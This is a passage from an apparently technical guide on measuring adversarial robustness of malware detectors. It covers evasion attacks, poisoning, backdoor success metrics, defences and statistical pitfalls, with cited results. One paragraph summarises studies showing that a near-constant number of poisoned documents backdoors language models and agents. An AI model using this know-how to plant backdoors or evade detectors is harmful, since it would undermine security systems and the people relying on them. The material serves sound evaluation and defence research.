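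The four defences that rely only on add-on detectors gave almost no protection. With at most ten changes, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of apps, about as often as against the undefended network.

PAD-SMA shows the danger of testing only part of a defence. The oblivious attack, which targeted only the main model, fooled that model every time, but the add-on detector caught nearly all of the altered apps, so the attack success rate (ASR) was 3.32%. When the attack targeted both models, the ASR was 94.56%.

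An earlier evaluation tested PAD-SMA against 15 gradient-based attacks without limiting the number of changes, and none exceeded an ASR of 16.55%. The new attack reached 94.56%, but the best older attack reached 79.90% when Jafari and Shameli-Sendi reran older attacks with 10,000 steps and settings tuned to each defence. Other differences between the two evaluations may have contributed to the increase, but running known attacks properly seems to have raised the ASR more than the new attack did.

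Part of the improvement came from how the attacks handled binary features. Gradient attacks produce fractions such as 0.3, which the evaluator has to convert into 0 or 1, and simple rounding can undo the attack. The new method starts from the original app and switches features one at a time, beginning with those the attack changed most, until the app evades detection. Against the undefended network, a well-known attack called CW succeeded on every app with the new method, but on only 49% with the better of two older rounding methods. An evaluator using that older method could have concluded that a network with no defence resists about half of the attacks.

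Comparing gradient attacks with attacks that use no gradients is another way to detect a weak attack. Against the defence AT-MaxMA, one gradient attack had an ASR of 33%, while Mimicry, which makes malware resemble harmless apps and uses no gradients, reached 83%. Someone who had run only the gradient attack would have greatly overestimated the defence's robustness.

The results are an imperfect ranking of the defences. The FPRs differ widely, and those of the two most robust systems are about a hundred times the 0.1% that many operators want, so part of their advantage may come from flagging more apps. The size of the test set is also unclear, since the paper reports attacking 3,104 malicious test apps, but a fifth of the malware would be about 2,317. σ-binary is a feature-space attack, and an attacker who had to build working apps might succeed less often.

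### Full knowledge against no knowledge

An attacker with full knowledge should succeed at least as often as one without it, but only if both can make the same changes. In the tests by Bostani and colleagues mentioned earlier, EvadeDroid usually won without any knowledge of the model, but the white-box attack, PK-Greedy, had to choose from a different set of changes.

This complicates one of the checks above. If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack on images, gradient masking is the likely reason. With malware, the gradient-free attack may instead have had a better set of changes available. The evaluator can separate the two explanations by rerunning the gradient attack with the gradient-free attack's set of changes.

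A model can also resist one of the two attacks much better than the other. Bostani and colleagues trained a neural network on malware altered by PK-Greedy. Its robust accuracy, the share of attacked malware it still caught, was 63.6% against PK-Greedy but 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Testing the network only with the attack used in training would have missed its weakness to EvadeDroid.

### Equal conditions for comparing attacks

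An attack consists of a set of permitted changes and a strategy for choosing among them. If a new attack brings both a new strategy and new changes, a higher ASR does not show which of them helped. Unequal access to the detector causes the same problem. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives every attack in its comparison the same permitted changes and the same access, a rule it calls attacker parity.

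Their study consists of 379,680 attack evaluations on seven Android malware detectors. All attacks could insert the same pieces of code from harmless apps. They could submit each app to the target detector at most 20 times and received only its verdict. They used a substitute model trained on other data to plan their changes. For each repetition and feature set, the test apps were malware that all seven detectors caught without an attack, so differences in ordinary detection could not affect the attack success rate.

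The table shows the average ASR when the substitute had the same model type, features and training period as the target, and the average across all 1,764 combinations of substitute and target.

| Attack | Closely matched substitute | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% |
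| Random choice | 62.6% | 59.4% |

Random choice did about as well as two of the published attacks. Most of their success therefore came from the changes they could make, and their strategies added little under these conditions. REPLICANT's strategy did 19 percentage points better than random choice across all combinations.

The results also support Bostani and colleagues' explanation for EvadeDroid's success. When PK-Greedy, which is based on the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, and EvadeDroid had the same changes and a closely matched substitute, PK-Greedy evaded DeepDrebin, one of the neural networks, 94.5% of the time and EvadeDroid evaded it 69.1% of the time. EvadeDroid no longer had an advantage, although the two studies used different data and models, and neither attack had full knowledge in this comparison.

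Comparing attacks under equal conditions can handicap an attack designed for other conditions. EvadeDroid and AdvDroidZero normally use the target's scores, but here they had to use the substitute's scores, which are a poorer guide when the models differ. The comparison shows which strategy works best with limited access, but gives little indication of what these attacks would achieve with the access they were built for.

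The choice of changes available to the attacker can also affect ASR more than the choice of defence does. In a white-box test, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using half of the available code pieces. REPLICANT's ASR was 8.7% when the attacker had the same half and 91.3% when the attacker had all of the pieces. The 8.7%, though correct for the first attacker, is a very poor estimate of the second attacker's success. McFadden and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as relative to the changes and data they used, not as an upper limit on evasion.

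### Choosing attacks and reporting the worst result per file

An evaluator can reduce the risk of relying on one weak attack by using several different ones:

1. Fix the permitted changes, budget and access before testing. Hold every attack to them, because a defence makes no promise about attacks outside its stated limits.
2. Run random changes as a baseline.
3. Add a strong gradient attack if the model has gradients, a search that uses only scores or verdicts, and an attack planned on a substitute model. Near-identical attacks add little.
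4. Design an adaptive attack that targets every part of the defence, and confirm that it works on the undefended model.
5. Apply the checks for failed attacks, fix any problems and rerun the affected files.
6. For each file, record whether any attack produced an evasive version that still works and stays within the budget.

The detector gets credit for a file only if it flags every version of it:

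detection rate under attack = (1/N) Σᵢ minₐ dᵢₐ

Here dᵢₐ is 1 if the detector flags file i after attack a, and 0 if a working version evades detection. The unaltered file counts as one of the versions, so dᵢₐ is also 0 for malware that the detector missed before the attack.

Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 malicious files. Attack P gets 300 of the 900 past it and attack Q gets 250, with 100 files in common. The detection rate is 60% under P and 65% under Q. Together, the attacks get 300 + 250 − 100 = 450 files past the detector, so the worst-case detection rate is 45%. Averaging the two rates would give 62.5%, which is the expected rate against an attacker who tries only one attack, chosen at random. Carlini and colleagues note that the best single attack often comes close to the combined result. The gap can be larger for malware, where attacks may change files in quite different ways.

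The combined result assumes that the attacker can try every attack. This is reasonable if the attacker has a copy of the detector and can test files in private. If the attacker has to query the real detector, all the attacks together must fit within one query limit.

If a detector makes random choices, an attack with many attempts will sometimes succeed by luck. The evaluator should therefore submit each apparently evasive file several more times and report how often it evades detection.

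## Measuring the damage done by poisoned training data

The damage done by poisoning is the difference in performance between a detector trained on clean data and the same detector trained on corrupted data. The errors to count depend on whether the attacker wants to make the detector worse in general, make it misjudge a few chosen files, or plant a backdoor that lets through any malware carrying a trigger.

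Testing a model only on clean data can miss some poisoning attacks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compared two attacks on image classifiers. One gave randomly chosen training images a wrong label. The other stamped a small white square on training images and labelled them all as the same class. With 20% of a set of handwritten digits mislabelled, the accuracy of logistic regression on clean images fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. With the white square on 20% of the images, accuracy on clean images fell only to 89.8%, but the model put 98.8% of the test images that carried the square into the attacker's class.

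### A metric for each aim

If the attacker wants to lower overall performance, the damage is the loss of detection at a fixed false positive rate:

loss = TPR of the clean model at FPR α − TPR of the poisoned model at FPR α

Each model gets its own threshold, set on harmless files that the attacker could not influence. An attacker who could add files to that set could include harmless ones with unusually high scores and push the threshold up. This metric also captures poisoning meant to cause false alarms. If the poison raises the scores of harmless files, the operator has to raise the threshold to keep the FPR at α, and the detector then misses more malware. An operator who keeps the old threshold gets more false alarms instead, so the evaluator should also report the poisoned model's FPR at that threshold.

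If the attacker has chosen particular files, the metric is

success on targets = targets misclassified as the attacker wished / targets that the clean model classified correctly

Some studies poison one target at a time, retrain the model and repeat. *SAGE* (2026), which tests a way of cleaning poisoned image data, reports the share of such trials in which the attack worked.

For a backdoor, the evaluator adds the trigger to malware in the test set and counts how much of it the poisoned model lets through:

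raw ASR = triggered malware that the poisoned model misses / all triggered malware

The evaluator reports this together with the model's TPR and FPR on files without the trigger, because a backdoor that ruined the detector's ordinary performance would soon be noticed. Papers use different denominators here too. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts all triggered malware, as in the formula, while *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) counts only triggered malware that a clean model detects.

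### Sixty chosen files

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make eight malware detectors misclassify 60 target files, 30 malicious and 30 harmless, without changing the targets. They made slightly altered copies of each target that antivirus products labelled wrongly, and added these copies to the detectors' training data. After training on clean data, all eight detectors classified every target correctly. After training with 100 poisoned copies per target, they misclassified an average of 92% of the targets.

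The detectors' average F1 on clean test files fell only slightly, from 97.43% to 97.37%. The targets came from a test set of about 48,000 files, so even 60 errors on them would lower accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points. An evaluator therefore has to test the targets separately.

Some targets may be misclassified after any retraining, even on clean data, because the original clean model classified them correctly by only a narrow margin. Training a second clean model from a different random start and counting the targets it gets wrong would show how often this happens.

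The average also combines two attacks that are not equally practical. Yang and colleagues took their labels from 13 antivirus products, as a substitute for a larger service such as VirusTotal. When they sent 30 altered harmless files to VirusTotal, the average number of products that flagged a file rose from 0 to 26, enough for most dataset builders to label it malicious. For 30 altered malicious files, the average fell from 52 to 29, so a dataset builder would normally still label them correctly. The 87.5% success rate on harmless targets therefore depends on label errors that an attacker could cause on VirusTotal, while the 96.7% rate on malicious targets depends on using only the 13 products.

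### Why the comparison needs a clean model

A detector trained on clean data misses some triggered malware too. It misses a certain amount of any malware, and adding the trigger changes the file, which can work as a weak evasion attack. Suppose the evaluator trains one model on clean data and one on poisoned data, sets both to the same FPR, and finds these miss rates:

| | Ordinary malware missed | Triggered malware missed |
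|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 4% | 15% |
| Poisoned model | 5% | 60% |

The raw ASR is 60%. The clean model already missed 15% of the same files, so poisoning added 45 points. The poisoned model is also slightly worse at detecting ordinary malware, and subtracting that loss leaves 44 points:

added by poisoning = 60 − 15 = 45 points

specific to the trigger = (60 − 15) − (5 − 4) = 44 points

The second calculation assumes that the general loss affects triggered and ordinary malware equally. For someone who already runs the poisoned detector, the relevant figure is 60%, because that share of triggered malware gets through whatever the cause. The poison's effect is 45 points, of which the backdoor accounts for 44. Even without poisoning, the trigger would have helped the attacker by 11 points, as the top row of the table shows.

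The definition used by Utomo and colleagues gives another figure. The clean model detects 85 of every 100 triggered files. If the poisoned model still misses the other 15, it misses 45 of the 85, an ASR of 53%. If it now detects those 15, it misses 60 of the 85, an ASR of 71%. The table doesn't show how many of those 15 the poisoned model misses, so the evaluator has to compare the two models file by file.

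The clean model's error rate can differ greatly from one task to another. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies an attack on image classifiers that changes only the labels of training images. The attacker relabels 1,500 of 50,000 images so that the model confuses one class with another whenever a trigger is present. Even for models trained on clean labels, the measured success rate was 0.001 for trucks classified as deer and 0.061 for dogs classified as cats, because dogs look more like cats than trucks look like deer. After one defence, the rates were 0.002 for trucks and 0.243 for dogs. The truck rate is about the same as the clean model's, but the dog rate is still 18 percentage points higher.

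The evaluator has to train the clean model with the same architecture, settings and clean files as the poisoned one, or the comparison will include the effect of any differences in these. When a vendor updates an existing detector with new files, the right baseline is the old detector updated with clean new files. Comparing the poisoned model with the detector from before the update would mix the effect of the poison with that of the new data.

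### Poison rate and the number of poisoned samples

The usual measure of the attacker's budget is the poison rate:

poison rate = poisoned training samples / all training samples

Xin and colleagues measure the poison rate as a share of the whole training set, so 320 poisoned files in a set of 32,000 give a rate of 1%. Other papers use a different denominator. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) divides by the number of samples in the attacker's target class when the attack leaves labels unchanged. With ten classes of equal size, a rate of 50% by that definition is 5% of the whole training set. In a balanced malware dataset, 1% of all files is 2% of the harmless ones.

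Yang and colleagues give a poison rate of 0.06% for their main result, but this counts the poison for only one target. The training set contained poison for all 60 targets at once, which made up 3.7% of the set. The lower figure is still informative, because when they attacked one malicious and one harmless file separately, with 100 poisoned copies each, both attacks worked on all eight detectors.

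Even a clearly defined poisoning rate does not fully describe the attacker's budget. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) kept the rate at 1% while changing the size of an image training set, and found no consistent trend in how well the attacks worked. For large language models, the number of poisoned samples seems to matter more than the rate. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of language-model agents, likewise found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. It also found that, near the minimum number needed, the random seed determined whether the model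 learned the backdoor.

If malware detectors behave the same way, a vendor with 32 million training files could be vulnerable to the same 320 poisoned files, a rate of 0.001%. These studies did not test whether they do, and a detector with hand-made features differs greatly from a language model. An evaluation should therefore report both the number of poisoned files and the poisoning rate, and ideally repeat the attack with a larger clean training set.

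The choice of files to poison can matter as much as their number. Utomo and colleagues planted backdoors in decision-tree detectors by adding a trigger to harmless training samples. On 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024, with a poison rate of 1% and the same rule for setting the trigger's values, the attack success rate was 16% when they poisoned random harmless samples and 99% when they poisoned harmless samples that resembled malware. This was a feature-space attack, so an attacker working with real programs might do less well.

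### Control over labels

In a clean-label attack, the attackers cannot choose the labels of their samples, so they need samples that an honest labeller will put in the class they want. For a malware backdoor, these are usually harmless programs that contain the trigger. The detector learns from them to treat the trigger as a sign that a program is harmless.

Košťál and Jureček measured how much the labels matter, using the altered malware described earlier. Their public dataset contains 44,347 altered files sorted by family and 33,596 sorted by type, with detector scores for each. They trained new decision-tree detectors on ordinary files plus some of the altered ones, varying the altered files' share of the training data from 0.1% to 20% and the share of altered files labelled harmless from none to all. This gave 99 detectors for each collection, which they tested on ordinary files and on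 other altered malware.

In the collection sorted by family, a detector trained without altered files missed 26.1% of the altered malware in the test. When mislabelled altered files made up 0.5% of the training data, it missed 92.8%. F1 on ordinary files was 0.996 in both cases. When all the added files were correctly labelled, the detector generally missed less altered malware than it did without them, because they served as adversarial training. Mislabelling a fifth of them was enough to reverse the benefit. The number of files an attacker contributes is therefore a poor measure of the threat unless the evaluator also knows how many are mislabelled.

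In the collection sorted by type, the detector missed 72.9% of altered malware before any poisoning, so a miss rate of 92.8% after poisoning would have been an increase of only about 20 points.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The clean detector's F1 of 0.996 partly reflects how similar the files within each family are, and it caught only 28% of the malware from the other collection. After the poisoning tests, Košťál and Jureček discovered that one of their tools had sometimes produced the same altered file from different originals. They removed the faulty files from the published dataset and expect that these files had little effect on the tests. However, if copies ended up in both the training and the test data, the poison would look more effective than it was. They also trained only one detector per combination, so the results do not show how much performance varies between training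 runs.

In a clean-label attack, the evaluator should check that the poisoned files would get the intended label. Xin and colleagues sent 200 of theirs to VirusTotal, and 1% got flags from at least five products. But under the EMBER2024 labelling rule, a file counts as harmless only if no product flags it, and these files averaged about 0.5 flags each. Up to about half of them could therefore have had a flag, and a dataset builder following the rule would have left those out. An attacker might then need to submit up to twice as many files as the poison rate suggests. When Xin and colleagues built their poison from pieces of malware instead, 97% of it got flags from at least five products.

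### Clean accuracy and single training runs

Training is partly random, for example in the order of the training files, so two runs on the same poisoned data can produce a strong backdoor and a weak one. Xin and colleagues repeated their main experiments with five random seeds, which reveals this variation.

Their attack, RAMP, first alters harmless programs so that the detector gives them high scores, then adds the trigger. Because these programs are now harder to classify as harmless, the detector is more likely to learn to rely on the trigger. The padding variant puts the added bytes into unused parts of the file, and the shift variant makes room for them by moving the file's first section. The team used the poisoned files to update two raw-byte detectors, MalConv and its successor MalConvGCG. For comparison, they tested an attack that adds only the trigger. The table gives the results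 at a poison rate of 1%.

| Detector | Attack | Mean ASR | Standard deviation of ASR | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Trigger only | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.9883 | 0.9878 |
| MalConv | RAMP, padding | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.9883 | 0.9875 |
| MalConv | RAMP, shift | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.9883 | 0.9872 |
| MalConvGCG | Trigger only | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.9869 | 0.9868 |
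| MalConvGCG | RAMP, padding | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.9869 | 0.9871 |
| MalConvGCG | RAMP, shift | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.9869 | 0.9871 |

With the padding variant, MalConv's accuracy on clean files fell from 0.9883 to 0.9875, a difference of about six files in a test set of 8,000. The same poisoned models missed an average of 73% of the test malware, or about 2,900 files, once it carried the trigger. A normal score on clean files is therefore no evidence that a detector is free of backdoors. Utomo and colleagues found the same on the 2018 version of EMBER. Across 16 versions of their attack, mean accuracy stayed between 97.6% and 98.0%, while mean ASR ranged from 6% to 99%.

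Part of the 73% may be malware that a clean model would also miss. After the trigger-only attack, MalConv missed about 5% of triggered malware, and a clean model would probably miss no more than that. By this rough estimate, poisoning added at least 67 percentage points to the miss rate.

A standard deviation of 0.19 means that a single run could easily have given an ASR of 0.55 or 0.90. Testing more files would not reduce this variation. With about 4,000 malicious test files, the confidence interval for one model's ASR extends only about 1.5 percentage points either side, but it applies to that model alone. To estimate the average over training runs, the evaluator has to treat each run as one observation. Five runs with this mean and standard deviation give a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 0.96, if the results are roughly normally distributed.

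Some of the differences in the table are therefore too small to interpret. The padding variant beat the shift variant on MalConv by 8 points, which could be chance. On MalConvGCG, RAMP's 4-point advantage over the trigger alone is much smaller than the variation between runs. At a poison rate of 10%, the padding variant raised the mean ASR on that detector from 0.27 to 0.46, but even this is only weak evidence of a gain, because there were five runs and both figures have standard deviations of about 0.2.

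Accuracy on a balanced test set also does not determine the FPR. A detector with an accuracy of 0.9875 could have an FPR of up to 2.5%. An FPR of 0.1% would probably require a higher threshold, and both the clean and the poisoned model would then miss more triggered malware.

### Scoring a defence against backdoors

A defence can filter the training data, change how the model learns, repair the finished model or screen the files it receives. Filters have their own metric, poison recall, which is the share of poisoned samples they remove. Utomo and colleagues tested Isolation Forest, a filter that looks for unusual samples. It found all the poison from an attack with an ASR of 98% but none from an attack with an ASR of 87%. The attack with the lower ASR is therefore more dangerous to a developer who uses this filter.

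Poison recall is hard to interpret when it lies between these extremes. If a filter removes 900 of 1,000 poisoned files, the remaining 100 may or may not be enough to create a backdoor, so the evaluator has to retrain the detector on the filtered data and measure the ASR again.

Dey and Islam compared several filters that look for wrong labels, letting each remove the same number of images. On images of dogs and cats, a published method called Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUC than their own filter (0.959 against 0.951). But after retraining, the attack still succeeded on 67% of triggered images with Confident Learning, against 26% with their filter. The two measures can disagree because AUC reflects the whole ranking, while a filter deletes only the images at the top.

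Filters also delete clean data. In a test with trucks and deer, the defence SPECTRE cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 1.0% by deleting 10,000 of the 50,000 training images. The filter by Dey and Islam cut it to 0.2% by deleting 2,981, and the retrained model was also more accurate on clean images (92.2% against 90.9%). *SAGE* therefore reports how much of the training set a defence removes and how much of the removed data was clean. It also gives the success rate without a defence. This was only 15% to 35% for one attack and 95% to 100% for another, so reducing the first to zero is a much smaller achievement.

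A low ASR can also mean that the defence has ruined the detector. Xin and colleagues tried Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for training samples that the model learns unusually quickly and then makes the model unlearn them. On MalConvGCG, the ASR fell from 22% to zero, but accuracy on the balanced test set fell to 50%, which suggests that the detector was flagging every file. On MalConv, the method found none of the 320 poisoned files. Accuracy fell to 56% and the ASR rose to almost 100%.

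These tests on MalConv started from a model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 95%, although the average over five runs was 73%. Another defence, which prunes rarely active parts of the network, lowered that model's ASR to 89%. The comparison is fair for this model, but the reduction might differ for a model with a weaker backdoor.

To separate these effects, the evaluator needs four models, one for each combination of clean or poisoned training data, with or without the defence. The following figures extend the earlier example, again with the same FPR for every model.

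| | Ordinary malware missed | Triggered malware missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data, no defence | 4% | 15% |
| Poisoned data, no defence | 5% | 60% |
| Clean data, defence | 7% | 18% |
| Poisoned data, defence | 8% | 25% |

The defence lowers the raw ASR from 60% to 25%. Only 7 points of that 25% are due to the poison, because a defended model trained on clean data would miss 18% anyway. If nobody has poisoned the data, the defence makes the detector miss an extra 3% of ordinary malware.

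### What a review of 183 papers found

Few papers report all of this. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. The table shows how many reported or tested each of three basic things.

| | AI conferences | Security conferences |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | about 65% | about 80% |
| Accuracy on clean inputs | about 48% | about 39% |
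| An attacker who adapts to the defence | about 55% | about 67% |

Only about 5% of the papers reported how long their defence takes to run, and most did not discuss how it affects a model without a backdoor. Over 73% of the defences were tested on one of two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Few of the tests included clean-label attacks, the kind that Xin and colleagues and Utomo and colleagues use against malware detectors.

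Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a defence called AIBD kept the average ASR near zero at poison rates of up to 1%. But the average accuracy was about 3%, and hardly better with no poison at all. Reporting only the ASR would have made the defence look successful. The team used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have given better results.

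Abad and colleagues also repeated one experiment ten times for each defence. Accuracy on clean inputs was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate (ASR) varied widely for more than half of them. They therefore recommend repeating runs and reporting the spread of the results, along with running times and results for models without a backdoor.

Adaptive attackers can also change the ranking of defences. The filter that did best in Dey and Islam's tests found 1.4% of the wrong labels when the attacker chose them to evade it. A cruder filter, which had done worse in every earlier comparison, found 58.5% of the same labels.

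## Measuring what a defence gains and what it costs

In the earlier example, detector B had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than detector A but missed more malware. A defence can produce the same result merely by changing which files the detector flags before the attack. Suppose an undefended detector flags 900 of 1,000 malicious files. Of those, 600 score far above the threshold, and an attack succeeds on only 10% of them. The other 300 score just above the threshold, and the attack succeeds on 80% of them. Now suppose the only effect of a so-called defence is to make the detector miss those 300 files before any attack.

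| | Undefended | "Defended" |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Lost to the attack | 60 + 240 = 300 | 60 |
| ASR | 33% | 10% |
| Detection rate under attack | 60% | 54% |

The ASR falls by more than two-thirds, although no file has become harder to disguise.

### Attacking only the malware that every model catches

Li and colleagues avoid this distortion by attacking the same files on every model. They set each model's threshold for the same FPR, find the malware that all the models flag, and attack only those files. If Fₘ is the set of malicious files that model m flags, the shared set is

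S = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₖ

ASR of model m = files in S that evade model m / all files in S

In the example, S is the 600 high-scoring files. Both detectors then have an ASR of 10%, which correctly shows that the defence made no file harder to disguise. McFadden and colleagues used the same restriction when comparing attacks on seven Android detectors.

The drawback is that S holds only the files that are easiest to detect. If one model misses a file, it is excluded for all of them, and the first files to be excluded tend to be those near the threshold, which attackers can disguise most easily. The ASR on S is therefore probably lower than the ASR over everything a model flags. For the undefended detector in the example, the ASR is 10% on S and 33% over everything it flags.

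The shared set can also become very small. Li and colleagues studied nine models, and the table shows how many malicious files all nine flagged.

| Test month (2024) | FPR 0.5% | FPR 1% | FPR 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 97 | 270 | 453 |
| September | 54 | 188 | 317 |
| October | 85 | 332 | 482 |
| November | 257 | 331 | 541 |
| December | 130 | 224 | 359 |

The 54 malicious files that remain at the strictest setting are 4% of the dataset's 1,337 from September. If three of the 54 evade a model, the ASR is 5.6%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 2% to 15%. In this study, the average ASR of a real attack was 13% without a defence and 3% with the best defence, both inside that interval.

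Adding one weak model to the comparison shrinks S and changes the ASR of every other model. An evaluator can limit this by comparing each defended model separately with the undefended one, so that a weak model affects only its own result. The evaluator should also report the detection rate under attack over all malware next to the shared-set ASR, because that rate includes the files that S leaves out.

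### Nine models over five months

The detector in this study, AdvDA, turns each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network originally trained on photographs. Its owner updates it every month, using a fixed set of files from March to May 2024 plus 500 labelled files from the current month. Li and colleagues tested each update on the following month's malware at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. With five updates, this gave 15 tests of each model.

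They used the two attacks described near the start. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the white-box feature-space attack, shifts every pixel by up to 2 or up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. MalGuise, the attack on real programs, may enlarge a file by at most 5%.

The nine models are the undefended detector and eight adversarially trained versions of it. Six were trained on PGD attacks and two on MalGuise attacks. They also differ in whether training used attacks on only the recent files or on the older ones too. PGD attacks on the older files either maximise the classification error or move the model's prediction as far as possible from its original value. The table gives averages over the five months, and over the three operating points where these apply.

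| Attack used in training | ASR, PGD up to 8 | ASR, MalGuise | TPR without attack | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD up to 2, recent files | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| PGD up to 2, all files, error | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD up to 2, all files, shift | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 |
| PGD up to 8, recent files | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
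| PGD up to 8, all files, error | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| PGD up to 8, all files, shift | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% | 1.08 |
| MalGuise, recent files | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, all files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Attacking the older files as well as the recent ones during training cut PGD's ASR from 28.6% to 3.2% or 3.7% when both training and test used shifts of up to 2. Most of this benefit disappeared when the attacker used shifts of up to 8, so testing only at the training budget would have greatly overstated the protection.

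Against MalGuise, training on attacked recent files cut the ASR from 12.9% to 5.1% and left the TPR almost unchanged. Training on attacked older files as well cut the ASR to 3.2%, the lowest in that column, but the detector then missed most undisguised malware. Its TPR fell by 32 to 44 percentage points, depending on the operating point.

Multiplying each TPR by 1 − ASR gives a rough detection rate under MalGuise of 61% without a defence, 66% after training on recent files and 30% after training on all files. These estimates are probably too high, because each ASR comes from the malware that is easiest to detect. Training on all files is still clearly a bad choice, because MalGuise would have to succeed on 57% of the malware that the undefended detector flags before that detector caught only 30%.

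The drop in MalGuise's success rate from 12.9% to 5.1% is harder to judge because the rate was already low without the defence. Li and colleagues think the image network is insensitive to small local changes. They also ran the attack on MalConv, the raw-byte detector, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the attack software works. A longer search or a looser size limit might still have raised the success rate against the undefended model. The results also varied a lot between months, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points for the undefended model.

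### Weighing the loss on ordinary malware

A defence that lowers the TPR without attack may still be worth having if attackers disguise enough of their malware. If they disguise a share q of it, then

overall TPR = (1 − q) × TPR without attack + q × TPR under attack

Let L be the percentage points that the defence loses without attack and G the points it gains under attack. The defence raises the overall TPR if

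q > L / (L + G)

In the adversarial training example near the start, L is 6 and G is 18, so the defence is a net benefit once attackers disguise more than 25% of their malware. For MalGuise training on recent files, L is 0.3 and G is roughly 5, so the threshold is about 5%. For training on all files, G is negative, so no value of q would justify the defence.

Operators seldom know q, and it may rise once attackers learn that a disguise works. But if an evaluator publishes L and G, operators can plug in their own estimates of q.

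The results should list computing time separately. The MalGuise defence with the lowest ASR took 76.8 times as long per update as ordinary training. Attacking the older files accounted for 17.66 of its 18.40 hours, even with 30 parallel processes. Training on attacked recent files took only 3.2 times as long as ordinary training. An operator who updates the detector once a month might accept 18 hours, but one who updates it every few hours could not. For this defence, the lost detections are a more serious drawback than the computing time.

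### Relative robustness

Detectors start with different levels of robustness, which makes gains hard to compare. Bostani and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible. If Rᵥ is the percentage of attacked malware that the undefended model still catches and Rₕ the percentage for the hardened model,

relative robustness = (Rₕ − Rᵥ) / (100 − Rᵥ) × 100

A defence that raises robust accuracy from 10% to 55% scores (55 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 50%. One that raises it from 60% to 80% scores (80 − 60) / (100 − 60), also 50%. When the models with and without the defence face the same files, the score is the relative fall in successful attacks, which each of these defences halves.

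The remaining risk is very different. Of 1,000 disguised files, 450 get past the first hardened detector and 200 get past the second. Someone choosing a detector needs those two numbers. Relative robustness is more useful to a researcher testing whether a training method works equally well on different models or features.

The measure becomes unstable when the undefended model is already robust. Going from 98% to 99% also scores 50%, but in a test with 200 files that gain is two files. At a baseline of 100%, the formula divides by zero. The measure also leaves out performance on ordinary malware. For MalGuise, training on recent files scores 60% and training on all files scores 75%, although the second defence loses more than half of the original detections.

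### When training against one attack fails against another

Adversarial training often protects mainly against the attack that supplied the training examples. Bostani and colleagues studied this by training more than 1,000 Android detectors, which took over six months. They varied the dataset, the features, the model type, the attack used in training, that attack's budget and the share of malware it altered. Of the two feature sets, DREBIN had 10,000 features after selection and RAMDA had 379. To measure robustness, they applied the white-box attack PK-Greedy and the black-box attack EvadeDroid to 1,000 malicious apps.

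The network mentioned earlier, which scored 63.6% against PK-Greedy and 0.3% against EvadeDroid, had trained on PK-Greedy with the DREBIN features. The same kind of network did better overall after training on JSMA, a feature-space attack that ignores whether a working app could have the altered features. That network's robust accuracy was 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. Training on realistic examples gave narrower protection here than training on unrealistic ones.

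Bostani and colleagues explain this by the features each attack changes. Training on altered apps makes a model more robust to changes in particular features, so it helps against another attack only if that attack changes the same ones. This overlap seems more common when the feature set is small. With the 379 RAMDA features, a network trained on EvadeDroid resisted both attacks well. A linear model trained on EvadeDroid caught 31.7% of the malware altered by PK-Greedy when the model used the RAMDA features, but only 0.5% when it used the DREBIN features.

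How much hardening lowered F1 on unaltered apps depended on the model. With the DREBIN features, the network's F1 was 88.9% before hardening and stayed close to that after most kinds of training. The linear model's F1 fell from 86.1% to 72.6% after training on PGD with up to 100 changed features, but only to 85.1% after training on PK-Greedy. These scores were not measured at a fixed FPR, so they give little indication of how much worse a hardened detector would perform in use.

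Realistic training examples also take longer to generate. PGD and JSMA take at most 0.09 seconds per altered app, while PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid take more than 200 seconds. Working out in advance how each code change affects the features cut this time to about one second. Even so, training a network on PK-Greedy examples could take about 15 hours for each pass through the training data.

Some of the results may reflect chance in training. A decision tree trained on PGD with the RAMDA features had a robust accuracy of 58.1% with a training budget of 50 changes, 18.8% with 55 and 49.2% with 60. Bostani and colleagues fixed the random seeds because repeating every experiment would have taken too long. Fixed seeds make the results reproducible, but one run at each budget cannot show whether the dip at 55 was caused by the budget or by chance.

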